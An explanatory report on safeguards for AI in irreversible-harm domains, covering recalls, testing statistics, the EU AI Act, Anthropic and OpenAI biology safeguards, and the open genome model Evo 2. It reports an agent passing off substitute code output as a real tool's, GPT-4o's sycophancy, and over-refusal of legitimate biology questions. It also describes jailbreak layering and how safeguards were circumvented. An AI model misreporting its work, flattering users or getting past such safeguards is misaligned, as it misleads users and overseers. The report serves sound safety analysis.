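# Safeguards for AI in biological design, trading and weapons when a failure cannot be undone

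## How recalls work and when they cannot help

A recall is the return or repair of a faulty product after its maker has sold or released it. American recalls in 2025 covered about 29 million vehicles in 891 campaigns, according to the *2025 Annual Report Safety Recalls* (2026) from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates road vehicle safety in the United States. Recalls depend on someone noticing a fault while the harm is still small, and on there being time to correct it.

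Artificial intelligence is now used in some fields where a recall may not help. AI models propose new proteins and whole genomes, trading programs send orders faster than anyone can read them, and automated systems pick out targets for missiles. Each of these can fail irreversibly, meaning that nobody can undo the main effects at any realistic cost, even after stopping the system. Protection then has to come from safeguards (measures that make a failure less likely or limit its harm) that are already in place when the failure begins.

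### The steps of a recall

Under US law, a vehicle recall begins when the maker or the regulator, NHTSA, decides that a vehicle has a safety defect or breaks a federal safety standard. The maker then files a report that identifies the product, summarises the problem and describes a free remedy, as NHTSA's *Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2025) explains. Owners must get a letter within 60 days of that filing, and a second one later if the remedy is not ready in time. The remedy is usually a repair, though the law also allows a replacement or a refund. Dealers may not hand over a new vehicle under recall until it has had the repair. The maker sends NHTSA eight quarterly reports and then three annual reports on how many vehicles it has fixed.

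NHTSA uses those figures to calculate the completion rate. It divides the number of vehicles that makers have repaired, or have inspected and found sound, by the number recalled, not counting those exported, scrapped or stolen.

A small Tesla recall from 2025 shows how slowly recalled cars can get repaired. It covered 91 cars with the wrong horn pad, which could keep the horn from sounding. Tesla began notifying owners on 20 May 2025. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 25V172* (2026) lists the total number of cars repaired as of five successive quarterly reports as 19, 43, 53, 61 and 66. By the last of these, from July 2026, about 73% of the cars had been repaired and 25 had not.

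The average completion rate for vehicle recalls begun in 2024 was 73.4%, the highest in the eleven years that NHTSA charts. The lowest was 61.5%, for recalls begun in 2021. Some very large recalls have much lower rates. One Ford recall of 1,280,726 vehicles was 39.2% complete after eight quarters, according to NHTSA's *Annual List of Recall Completion Rates*. Old vehicles and late parts both seem to lower completion rates. Nearly 80% of the recalls filed from 2021 to 2025 had a final remedy within 60 days, but those recalls covered only 53% of the vehicles, and 41 recalls, covering some six million vehicles, went more than a year without one.

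Software can make this process much faster. In an over-the-air update, the maker sends new code to the vehicle wirelessly, so the owner need not visit a workshop. On 10 April 2026 Tesla's engineers learned that a new software version could leave the reversing camera's screen blank for up to 11 seconds after the car woke up. They halted the release that day, and a corrected version began reaching customers on 11 April. Tesla formally decided to recall 218,868 cars on 27 April, sixteen days after the repair had begun, and planned to post the owners' letters on 3 July. By the filing of 21 May more than 99.92% of the cars had the fix, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26V283* (2026), which leaves at most about 175 without it. NHTSA warns against comparing completion rates between recalls, since shortages of parts hold some of them back. The rates are therefore a poor guide to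 makers' diligence, but the difference matters here because software fixes avoid those delays by needing no parts.

### Four conditions

Both Tesla recalls could work because four conditions held: someone detected the fault early, the maker could trace the copies, someone had the power to stop their use, and people could repair the harm or compensate for it.

Early detection matters most where harm accumulates. If a fault does damage at a steady rate, the total is roughly that rate multiplied by the time until somebody stops it. Damage built up this way at the trading firm Knight Capital in 2012. The blank camera screen in Tesla's cars was a mild case, as Tesla had found 27 warranty claims and two field reports that might relate to it and knew of no collision or injury.

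Tracing a recalled product depends on records of who owns it. Completion rates for tires, child seats and separate equipment are well below those for vehicles, which NHTSA attributes mainly to registration, since the states record who owns a car and the maker can therefore find the owner. AI models also differ in whether their copies can be traced. A hosted model runs on its developer's computers, so the developer can change it or withdraw it for everyone at once. Open weights are model files that a developer has published for anyone to download, copy and alter, and no register of the copies exists. The same distinction applies to biological design tools, which are AI models trained on biological data to predict or propose proteins, genes or genomes.

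Someone must have the power to stop a system's use, whether that is its owner, its maker, a regulator or an operator on the spot. A car maker can advise owners not to drive their cars, but it usually cannot force them to stop.

In law, repair can include money that courts award for losses no one can reverse, such as compensation to a family for a death. When judging safeguards, though, it would be a mistake to count such a harm as repaired. Compensation also requires a limited number of victims and somebody able to pay them.

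### Stopping and undoing

Stopping a system prevents further actions but does not undo the effects it has already had. Stopping and undoing are easy to confuse because, in an ordinary recall, a single visit to the workshop often seems to do both.

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, restricted its cars in 2026 weeks before it finished repairing them. In April six of its cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into freeway construction zones, and on 18 May seven more entered closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. The company restricted freeway driving the next day. It decided on a recall on 8 June, began sending out new software on 16 June, and had updated every car capable of driverless operation by 29 June, six weeks after the restriction, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Waymo owns all 3,871 vehicles, so it didn't have to contact other owners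 or persuade them to accept the repair.

Despite the repair, Waymo cars entered closed freeway lanes eight more times between 1 October and 6 November. A further software change on 6 November was supposed to reduce the problem, but three cars drove into coned-off lanes a few days later, according to Wilkins (2026) in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*. California then barred Waymo from the state's freeways, and the company ended freeway trips nationwide. The new recall covers 4,488 vehicles, apparently the entire fleet, and still had no final remedy at the end of November, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. The interim remedy is to keep the cars off freeways.

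Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the autumn incidents, so there was little to undo. If one of the cars had struck a road worker, switching off freeway driving would have protected other workers but could not have undone the injury.

A kill switch immediately halts one system or one firm's activity. A circuit breaker is a rule that pauses trading across a whole market when prices move too far or too fast. Other safeguards rely on a person to intervene. A system with a human in the loop needs a person's approval before each action, while a system with a human on the loop acts by itself under the supervision of a person who can step in.

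With a human in the loop, a system acts only if the person approves, whereas with a human on the loop, it acts unless the person intervenes. Suppose a system acts two seconds after it detects something, and its supervisor needs five seconds to understand the display. A supervisor on the loop would be too late to stop the first action and could prevent only the next one. That may be enough if the first action is a bad trade that the parties can cancel, but not if it is a missile launch. Requiring approval avoids this problem but adds delay, and it works only if the person has the time and information to refuse.

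When stopping comes too late, safeguards have to act earlier or limit the spread. Containment limits how far a failure can spread once it has begun, for example by capping how much money a program can commit. Managed access means checking users' identity and purpose before giving them a tool or dataset, with stricter checks for riskier tools. In synthesis screening, companies that make synthetic DNA or RNA check orders and the customers who place them before making anything.

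### Why testing cannot take the place of recall

Even thorough testing can rarely rule out the need to recall a system, as a simple calculation shows.

Let p be the chance that a system fails in any one use, and suppose that the uses are independent. The chance of getting through one use safely is 1 − p, and the chance of getting through n uses safely is (1 − p)^n. So the chance of at least one failure in n uses is

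1 − (1 − p)^n.

A small risk of failure becomes a near certainty if people take it often enough. If each use independently has a one in ten chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure in three uses is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.271, or about 27%. If each use has a one in a hundred chance, the chance of at least one failure is 63% over a hundred uses and 95% over three hundred.

The length of a convincing test follows from the same sum. If the true failure chance were one in a hundred, a tester would see 300 trials without a failure only about 5% of the time. A clean run of 300 therefore gives 95% confidence that the failure chance is below one in a hundred. In general the tester needs n large enough that (1 − p)^n falls to 0.05. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is very nearly −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is very nearly −p, so

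n ≈ 3/p.

The exact answer is 299 trials for one in a hundred and 29 for one in ten, where the rule gives 30. For one in a million, the tester needs about three million trials without a failure.

A system can also pass such a test and still be likely to fail in use. A system that fails once in 200 uses has about a 22% chance of passing the 300-trial test, but over 1,000 uses its chance of failing at least once is over 99%. Passing the test supports only the claim that the failure rate is below one in a hundred, which is true of this system.

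For very dangerous systems, the testing required would take impractically long. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, take the example of commercial aircraft. Regulators want catastrophic failures to be so rare that none is expected in the working life of all the aircraft of a given type, which means roughly one failure in a billion hours. After n hours of testing without failure, and with no other information, the best prediction is an even chance of another n hours without failure. The test would therefore have to last about a billion hours, or 115,000 years. Even with a thousand copies running side by side, it would take more than a century. The 95% standard would roughly triple these figures.

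Even at modest levels of risk, testing is reliable only if the trials are a random sample of real use, the tester can always tell success from failure, and the future resembles the past. An attacker searching for the one input that defeats a safeguard violates the random-sampling condition.

Aircraft nevertheless get certified, and they are very safe. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that engineers first examine the design until they have good reason to believe it contains few or no faults. If they are 95% confident of that, n hours without failure can support a prediction of another 10n. A new aircraft type might fly 100,000 hours in its first year, so 10,000 hours of testing would be enough to begin with, and each year without failure then supports the prediction for the next. The engineer Philip Koopman objects that this exposes early users to more risk than later ones. Bloomfield and Rushby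 agree, but hold that the initial risk is acceptable if the prior confidence is justified.

Part of the safety of a mature technology comes from recalls, which correct faults after release. In aviation, airlines report incidents, investigators study them, and regulators order repairs or, as with the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019, ground the fleet. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a statistical model by Peter Bishop in which, under plausible assumptions, finding and repairing faults considerably improves long-run safety, even if the repairs are imperfect and the fleet keeps flying in the meantime.

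The argument is weaker for AI because it starts from prior confidence in the system, which has to be justified by a detailed understanding of how the system works. Developers arrive at a machine-learning system's behaviour by experiment, training it on examples, and its inner workings remain opaque. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore consider such an understanding infeasible at present. They advise placing less trust in the AI component and surrounding it with several layers of simpler guards that engineers can check by conventional means.

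Recalls also depend on learning from a first failure, which is too late when the harm is irreversible. Bloomfield and Rushby say that resilience, their word for recovering and adapting after a failure, is "not directly applicable to systems that are too important to fail". They think the same techniques can help spot near misses, so that people can impose controls before a system reaches a critical stage. This seems right, though it requires that near misses occur and that someone recognises them, which cannot happen if a system's first visible fault is the catastrophe.

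### What the EU AI Act provides

The European Union's AI Act, published in July 2024, applies the idea of a recall to AI. Its strictest duties concern high-risk systems, which include AI in certain regulated products and AI used for listed purposes. Under Article 20, a provider that has reason to think its high-risk system breaks the rules must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate. If the system presents a risk, the provider must also investigate the causes and inform the authorities. Article 79 lets national authorities order correction, withdrawal or recall, and Article 14 requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to interrupt it with a stop button or similar control.

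The Act defines recall as getting a system back to its provider, taking it out of service or disabling its use. Withdrawal means keeping a system that is still in the supply chain from reaching the market. Both measures stop a system from being used or supplied. Compensation for harm already done falls under separate liability law.

The list of high-risk purposes in the 2024 text includes neither securities trading nor biological design. General-purpose models, such as large language models, have their own chapter, and Article 93 allows the European Commission to request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall one. A provider can comply if it hosts the model, but if it has released the weights openly, taking down its download page does not remove the copies on other people's computers.

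As of December 2026, Article 20 is law, but no provider has to comply with it yet. The Act's general date of application was 2 August 2026, but an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed the high-risk rules. Those for the separate list of purposes will apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products from 2 August 2028, according to European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026. One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems. Parliament approved the changes in June 2026, and the law's main provisions remain intact, according to European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026), a press release on the vote.

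Article 2 of the Act excludes AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever makes or uses it. In 2028, the Act will still not require anyone to recall a targeting system built only for an army.

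## Hosted AI models that can help with biology: safeguards before proof, and a forced withdrawal

Hosted models are among the easiest AI products to recall, but users keep the answers they have already received, and in biology the harm would come from what users later do with those answers. By 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI, two American companies that make large language models, could no longer rule out that their newest models would help someone make a biological weapon, and both strengthened their safeguards without waiting for proof.

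### Anthropic's decision in May 2025

In its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic commits not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate protections. The policy grades those protections into AI Safety Levels (ASLs) and sets capability thresholds for moving up a level. Every model Anthropic released before May 2025 was at ASL-2. A model needs ASL-3 protections if it could significantly help people with a basic technical education, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

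That month Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, although it had not established that the model crossed the threshold. Anthropic explained in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) that Opus 4 had clearly outperformed an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, on weapons-related test tasks. Some outside testers also found it qualitatively different from any model they had tried before. Anthropic was still evaluating Opus 4 at launch, and noted that a model's status takes longer to determine as it nears a threshold.

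Under the policy, the stronger protections can apply without proof of danger. Anthropic said when it announced the decision that they apply if a model reaches the threshold or if the company has not yet determined that the model is far enough below it. The company said it acted early because it wanted the protections ready before they became necessary and expected to need practice in running them. It kept the option of returning Opus 4 to ASL-2 if further tests showed that the model fell short of the threshold.

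That option is a large part of the case for acting early. Anthropic can remove protections that turn out to be unnecessary, having lost some computing power and annoyed some customers. But if necessary protections were missing, adding them later doesn't undo the help the model has already given people.

The main safeguard against misuse is a set of classifiers, which are language models that check users' requests and the model's replies in real time and block a narrow range of harmful content. Anthropic listed prohibited, borderline and clearly acceptable uses, generated artificial examples of each, and trained the classifiers on these examples. At launch, the classifiers covered only biological weapons.

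People try to get round such restrictions with jailbreaks, which are ways of phrasing a request so that the model ignores its limits. Anthropic concentrated on universal jailbreaks, which work reliably across many requests. Experts had told it that making these weapons takes a long time and often goes wrong, so a novice would need help repeatedly. The company did not try to block every isolated fact that anyone could look up.

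Anthropic's testers had already found a few jailbreaks that might have worked, and the company fixed them. It expects more, so it runs slower, more accurate monitors over past conversations, pays outsiders who report universal jailbreaks, and aims to strengthen the classifiers within days or weeks of discovering a new jailbreak. Such a repair resembles an over-the-air software recall, except that an attacker keeps whatever they obtained before it.

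ASL-3 also covers theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who stole them could run the model without classifiers or monitoring, and Anthropic could not withdraw it. The company added more than 100 security controls, including a requirement that a second person authorise any employee's access to the weights and a limit on how fast data can leave the systems that hold them. If the weights took up one terabyte and the limit were one megabyte a second, copying them out would take nearly twelve days, during which the company could notice and cut the connection. Anthropic designed these controls against criminals, terrorists and ordinary insiders, but not against state attackers who target the company specifically.

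Anthropic acknowledged that the safeguards have drawbacks. It called false positives, in which a classifier blocks a legitimate request, "inevitable", though it expected them to affect only a narrow range of traffic. The classifiers also need a moderate amount of extra computing power. Security and related work occupied 5.2% of the company's employees, near the low end of the 5–10% it had expected ASL-3 to require.

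### OpenAI's decision two months later

In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, a chatbot that can browse the web, run code and carry out tasks for its user. Under its Preparedness Framework, which plays the same role as Anthropic's policy, the company rates a model's biological capability as High if the model could meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm. OpenAI said in its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), a public report on the product's risks and safeguards, that it had no definitive evidence that the agent could do this but would treat it as High anyway. Fortune (2025) reported that it was the first OpenAI product with that rating.

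Anthropic had responded to a clear jump in test scores, whereas OpenAI had seen only an incremental increase. But OpenAI's earlier models were already very close to the High threshold, and it argued that several small improvements could together push a model past it. This is a sound reason for caution, because a company that waits for a single dramatic test result may never get one, and may discover that it passed the threshold several releases ago.

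The outside evidence was mixed. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, found that the agent performed about as well as o3, an earlier OpenAI model, except on tasks that involved finding and combining many sources. On ten very hard questions of that kind, the agent answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5. Seven biosafety experts spent three to five hours each with a version that had no refusal training. They thought it would substantially help graduate students and other researchers with laboratory experience, but that beginners would still lack practical skills. The agent also made mistakes that could have set a partly trained person back by months.

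OpenAI used several layers of safeguards. It trained the model to refuse to help with weapons and to withhold detailed, actionable help on dual-use topics, which have both peaceful and harmful applications. A fast classifier picks out conversations about biology and passes them to a slower reasoning model, which judges whether the user may see the answer. Staff and automated systems also look for dangerous users, whom OpenAI bans and, in extreme cases, may report to the police.

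Each layer let some things through. When experienced testers with relevant doctorates tried to extract forbidden material, the model alone responded safely to 87.9% of their prompts. The reasoning monitor caught 83.8% of the dangerous content in a separate set of difficult examples. If the two layers failed independently at those rates, about 2% of such attempts would get past both:

(1 − 0.879) × (1 − 0.838) ≈ 0.02.

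By the formula for repeated use, someone who made 100 attempts would then have an 87% chance of at least one success. This figure is only illustrative, because the test sets were deliberately hard and a trick that gets past the model may well get past the monitor too. One unsafe answer is also not nearly enough to make a weapon, and OpenAI thinks an attacker would have to keep probing for weeks or months. But the chance of success rises with each attempt, so it helps to limit attempts by banning accounts, which a developer can do only with a hosted model.

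Before the launch, FAR.AI, an outside safety research organisation, spent 40 hours testing the product and found three partial vulnerabilities, each of which defeated some layers of the safeguards but not all. It warned that the safeguards relied heavily on monitoring the model's reasoning, which could become a single point of failure. Even so, it judged the agent more resistant to biological jailbreaks than comparable models it had tested.

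### Biological capabilities in late 2026

OpenAI has continued to give its leading models the High rating. It treated GPT-5 as High as a precaution in August 2025, and did the same with GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna a year later. GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, released on 17 November 2026, are also rated High for biology, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). The next level, Critical, includes helping experts to create new threats. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) includes separate sets of tests for the two levels.

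Some of the newer tests measure research ability rather than knowledge. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes one in which the model predicts the results of 21 experiments that seven academics have run but not yet shared publicly. In another, the model has to invent methods for computational biology. OpenAI reasons that open-ended scientific creativity could lead to dangerous lines of research that are hard to foresee. A third test, by Sequitur Research, measures how much of a laboratory project the model can carry out alone, in simulation and with harmless organisms.

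SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found the model highly capable, with mixed changes from earlier models and no distinct step up in biology. SecureBio also had access to versions with different safeguard layers switched off. An early version without the external classifiers rarely refused requests to help evade the screening of DNA orders, though earlier OpenAI models had refused more often under the same conditions. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every such request.

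Versions with the full production safeguards had refused throughout, so testing only the finished product would not have revealed that one of its layers was barely working on this task. SecureBio received access on 26 October and delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the public release. The repair came in time because the outside testers could examine the layers separately before OpenAI released the model.

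Anthropic still uses the scheme it introduced with Opus 4. A 2026 risk report from Anthropic, which assesses the catastrophic risks posed by the company's systems, has an appendix on the ASL-2 and ASL-3 levels of protection and another on the security of model weights.

General models have also become much better at biological design. In July 2025 SecureBio asked ChatGPT agent to use a biological design tool to generate protein sequences. The agent couldn't install or run the tool, so it wrote substitute programs and presented their output as the tool's. A year later GPT-5.6 Sol did well at running protein-design projects and reproducing published biological AI tools, according to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, though OpenAI had switched off the model's biological filters for the test.

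On 24 November 2026, OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 models can design protein structures and sequences through reasoning and code. In laboratory tests, proteins based on the designs showed evidence of binding to five targets, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*. Specialised models helped supply sequences and choose candidates. About 11% of the designs bound their targets, UA.News reported that month.

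Binding a target is a routine goal in drug research, and it doesn't show that the models can design anything harmful. But it does complicate the regulation of biological design tools, because a rule that covers only models trained on biological data could miss a general chatbot that can do some of the same work. The developer of a hosted chatbot can partly fill that gap with its own classifiers and account checks.

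### Rollback and withdrawal

A rollback replaces a faulty version of a model with an earlier one. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users excessively, agreed with them too readily and sometimes encouraged their anger or impulsive plans. Before the launch, some of OpenAI's expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company's formal tests and trials with users had looked good. OpenAI began restoring the previous version on 28 April and took about a day to finish, as it explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

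Hundreds of millions of people used ChatGPT at the time, so this was far faster than a typical car recall. Users did not have to do anything, and the service stayed available. But OpenAI could not take back the advice the flattering version had given over those few days, or reverse any decisions people had made because of it.

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Fable 5 was the publicly accessible version of Mythos 5 (Brennan Center, 2026). Anthropic could not filter users by nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone, according to *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026), an article in Foreign Policy In Focus.

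The government lifted the controls nearly three weeks later, after Anthropic agreed to additional safeguards, and access began to return on 1 July, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*. According to the Foreign Policy In Focus article, the reversal suggests that such a restriction is hard to sustain while users can get comparable capabilities elsewhere. That may be right, but the additional safeguards could have been enough to satisfy the government.

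The order was based on general security concerns, not any known biological misuse, and it was separate from Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its models. It still matters for biology because it showed that a government can get a leading hosted model switched off for every user. Although the order was about foreigners, Americans also lost access to the models because the company had no way to comply more precisely.

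The legal basis for doing this again is unclear. An executive order of the same month called for a voluntary framework giving the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) nevertheless describes the result as licensing in practice. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress) makes the same argument, and notes that the administration reportedly finalised the framework in early August without publishing it.

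The government also pressed OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved partners. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, called the approval process "opaque, almost vibes-based", in remarks to Politico that PYMNTS quoted. If developers don't know what might trigger a withdrawal or whom it would cover, they can't prepare for one, for instance by building a way to exclude only some users.

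Withdrawing a model ends only future use, however the decision is made. If a user saved a dangerous answer on 11 June 2026, the order of 12 June did not delete it from their computer or make them forget it. Because the model is hosted, its developer can still trace who received what, as long as it keeps the conversations. It can search them for misuse, close accounts and alert the police, who may be able to intervene before the user acts on the information.

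Asking a person for approval works for many other irreversible actions but does little against deliberate misuse. OpenAI trained ChatGPT agent to ask the user for confirmation before it completes a purchase or sends an email, and in tests it always did so before financial transactions. This protects users from the agent's mistakes. But a user who is seeking a weapon will approve, so the safeguard has to act before the answer appears.

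### The burden on legitimate biologists

Biologists have reason to object to safeguards introduced before the danger is proven. Almost everyone who asks an AI model about biology has a legitimate purpose, and they are the ones who lose out when a question is wrongly blocked. OpenAI's category of high-risk dual-use biology includes work that could contribute to vaccines and other treatments, so the restrictions fall partly on research that protects people from disease.

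Some evidence suggests that the burden is real. When SecureBio compared Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.4 with a newer model, it noted that the two older models each refused between 35% and 90% of the questions in two of its tests. One test covers dangerous human pathogens, where many refusals are presumably intended. The other covers general practical help with molecular and cell biology, and even there the models refused at least a third of the questions. Both outscored the newer model on the questions they answered, so researchers were losing access to capable assistants.

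In OpenAI's tests of ChatGPT agent, about 35% of what the reasoning monitor flagged was acceptable. OpenAI said it had chosen to catch as many dangerous exchanges as possible, and that this would sometimes block safe ones. The test examples were unusually difficult, so the monitor should make fewer mistakes per conversation in ordinary use. But dangerous conversations are also much rarer in ordinary use, which raises the share of flags that are wrong. If one biology conversation in 100,000 were malicious, a monitor that caught 84% of those and wrongly blocked 1% of the rest would stop about eight malicious conversations and 10,000 innocent ones in every million.

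Whether that trade is acceptable depends on how much harm the eight would have done. Blocking 10,000 questions is a small loss if one of the eight could have contributed to an epidemic, but it prevents no harm if none of them would have got anywhere. The developers don't yet know which is closer to the truth, so they call their decisions precautionary. NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised OpenAI for acting without definitive evidence, but considered it an open question whether the company's safeguards could prevent misuse and still support beneficial work.

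The developers reply that they can lift restrictions for people they have checked, a form of managed access. Anthropic exempts vetted organisations from some of its classifiers, continues to monitor them, and can restore the restrictions if it sees misuse. OpenAI announced a similar programme alongside ChatGPT agent. It gives approved customers in fields such as biodefence detailed answers to dual-use questions but no help with weapons. OpenAI also makes a separate life sciences model, and its *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) lists trust-based access among that model's safeguards.

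This answers much of the objection for large institutions, but less of it for a student, a small start-up or a laboratory in a country where the companies have few contacts. Anthropic requires an existing relationship with the customer, proof that the organisation is legitimate, basic security and a history of following its rules. Newcomers will struggle to show all four. Some may turn instead to open-weight models, such as the genome model Evo 2, which no developer or government can switch off.

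## Evo 2, an open genome model, and the proposals for managed access

Evo 2 is a biological design tool that predicts and generates DNA sequences. The Arc Institute, a nonprofit research organisation in Palo Alto, California, built it with the chipmaker NVIDIA and researchers from Stanford and the University of California, and released it in February 2025. Arc published the weights, code and training data, so nobody can withdraw the model the way a developer can withdraw a hosted one. Its main protection against misuse is that Arc left certain viruses out of the training data. Several groups have since proposed that developers of riskier tools keep control of them and check who uses them.

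### How Evo 2 works

DNA is a chain of four kinds of chemical unit, called nucleotides, which biologists write as the letters A, C, G and T. Arc Institute trained Evo 2 to predict the next letter in a sequence, much as developers train chatbots to predict the next word. The training data came to 9.3 trillion nucleotides from more than 128,000 genomes, including those of bacteria, plants and humans, according to the institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code for all domains* (2025). The model can process up to a million nucleotides at once, which lets it relate distant parts of a genome.

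To predict well, a model has to learn the patterns that evolution has preserved, and these also help it to assess mutations. A mutation that makes a probable sequence very improbable may well have disrupted something the organism needs. In tests on BRCA1, a gene linked to breast cancer, Evo 2 was more than 90% accurate at telling harmless mutations from potentially harmful ones.

Evo 2 can also write new sequences, which Arc says can be as long as the genome of a simple bacterium. Turning such a sequence into a living thing requires making large DNA molecules and putting them into cells. This is slow and expensive, which limits how quickly anyone can test the designs, according to Progress Educational Trust's *Evo 2 marks first year as the largest fully open biological AI*. The peer-reviewed paper on the model, *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, appeared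 in Nature in March 2026, a year after the weights became public.

### Why nobody can call the weights back

The larger of Evo 2's two versions has 40 billion weights, according to NVIDIA. At two bytes each, they would take up about 80 gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick. Arc needed several months and more than 2,000 NVIDIA processors to train the model, but someone who downloads the weights gets the trained model without repeating that work.

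Arc cannot trace the copies or switch them off. If it found a serious fault, it could publish a corrected version and ask people to switch to it, but the old one would still work. Once a developer has shared every component of a model, some version of it will probably always be available, as Carter and Butchello (2026) point out in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, a paper for the nonprofit NTI.

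### Leaving viruses out of the training data

Arc trained Evo 2 without the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group of organisms that includes humans, other animals, plants and fungi. It kept the genomes of viruses that infect only bacteria. Arc reasoned that a model will be bad at designing things it was not trained on.

The developers reported that the exclusion worked as intended. Evo 2 did no better than chance at certain tasks involving the missing viruses. When testers tried to make it produce proteins from these viruses, the developers called the results "effectively random", according to ScienceBlog. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) reports that Evo 2 was also poor at predicting how mutations affect viruses that infect humans, and that the protein model ESM3 did worse on viruses after its developers left viral proteins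 out of its training data. Later research has questioned how durable this kind of protection is.

Excluding data suits an open model because every copy has the same gap, whereas classifiers like those around Claude and ChatGPT would not come with the download. But unlike a company that runs classifiers, Arc cannot strengthen its protection after release. The exclusion also makes the model less useful to people developing vaccines against human viruses.

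It is also unclear whether a model needs data on a particular virus before it can reproduce it, or whether it can extrapolate from a more general collection. Allison Berke of the research organisation RAND raises this problem in Scientific American's *Scientists are using AI to design new viruses. Should they be?*. If a model can extrapolate, developers would have to leave out much more data, and would find it harder to know when they had left out enough.

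### AI-designed viruses that infect bacteria

In September 2025 researchers at Arc and Stanford announced that they had used related Evo models to propose complete genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect only bacteria. They made 285 of these genomes in the laboratory, and 16 produced working viruses, The New York Times (2026) reported when the study appeared in Science the following August. Some multiplied faster than the natural virus they resembled. Combinations of them also overcame two strains of the bacterium E. coli that had become resistant to the natural virus, according to CIDRAP's *AI-created bacteriophage overcame resistant bacterial strains, but experts emphasize need for safeguards*. Doctors hope to use bacteriophages to treat infections that antibiotics no longer cure.

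For safety, the researchers used models trained without data on viruses that infect humans, animals, plants or fungi. They also chose a family of viruses that scientists have studied for almost a century and that infects only E. coli, and grew them in a harmless laboratory strain of the bacterium. Because viruses copy themselves, shutting down an experiment cannot stop one that has already escaped and begun to spread. Choosing a family that cannot infect people limited the possible harm before the researchers made any viruses.

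Outside scientists disagreed about how worrying the result was. Jordi García Ojalvo, a systems biologist in Barcelona, thought the risk was lower than that from ordinary chatbots, because people have to test the designs one by one in a laboratory and few work. Simon Clarke, a microbiologist at the University of Reading, was reassured by the team's restraint but saw no guarantee that others would be as careful. Both comments appear in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models*.

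García Ojalvo is right that laboratory work remains an obstacle. But about one in eighteen of the tested genomes worked, a rate high enough to be useful to a laboratory that can make a few hundred. The result comes from a small and unusually well-understood virus, and nobody yet knows whether the models would do as well with other groups of viruses. Gavi's *AI‑designed viruses are a test of whether biosecurity can keep pace* notes that the study doesn't show that AI can design a pandemic virus.

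No rule required the team to take these precautions. Moritz Hanke of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security called the exclusion of data "quite commendable", since developers get no guidance on what to do. In July 2026 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of the country's biomedical research, introduced a policy against experiments that make biological agents more harmful. The policy does not prohibit work done purely on computers unless it involves an "entity of concern". It is easy to decide whether a natural virus with a known history is one, but there is no agreed way to decide this for a virus that a model has just invented. Hanke raised this problem with The New York Times, asking what the risk is of something he has never seen before.

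Hanke and a colleague, Thomas Inglesby, wrote in a commentary published with the study that nobody should use these methods to generate genomes for viruses that infect humans, animals or plants. Existing countermeasures might not be able to contain the resulting viruses.

### NTI's framework for managed access

In a paper that NTI published in January 2026, Carter and Butchello set out how a developer could release a biological tool without giving up control of it. They interviewed developers, funders and biosecurity experts, and looked at six organisations that had restricted access to their tools or data or were considering it.

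Their framework depends on the difference between handing over a model and letting people use it. With an application programming interface (API), users send requests to a hosted model and get the results back. The host can see how people use the tool, keep its guardrails in place and close an account. Carter and Butchello therefore allow easier access through an API than they do to the full model, by which they mean its code, data and weights. They sort tools into four levels of risk:

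| Risk level | Example | Who may have the full model | Who may use it through an API |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (very low) | A model that predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2 (low) | A general model trained on very diverse DNA or protein sequences, without laboratory validation | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3 (medium) | A model that designs variants of one virus used in gene therapy and is unlikely to work for others | Legitimate users with a reason to need it | Identifiable, legitimate users |
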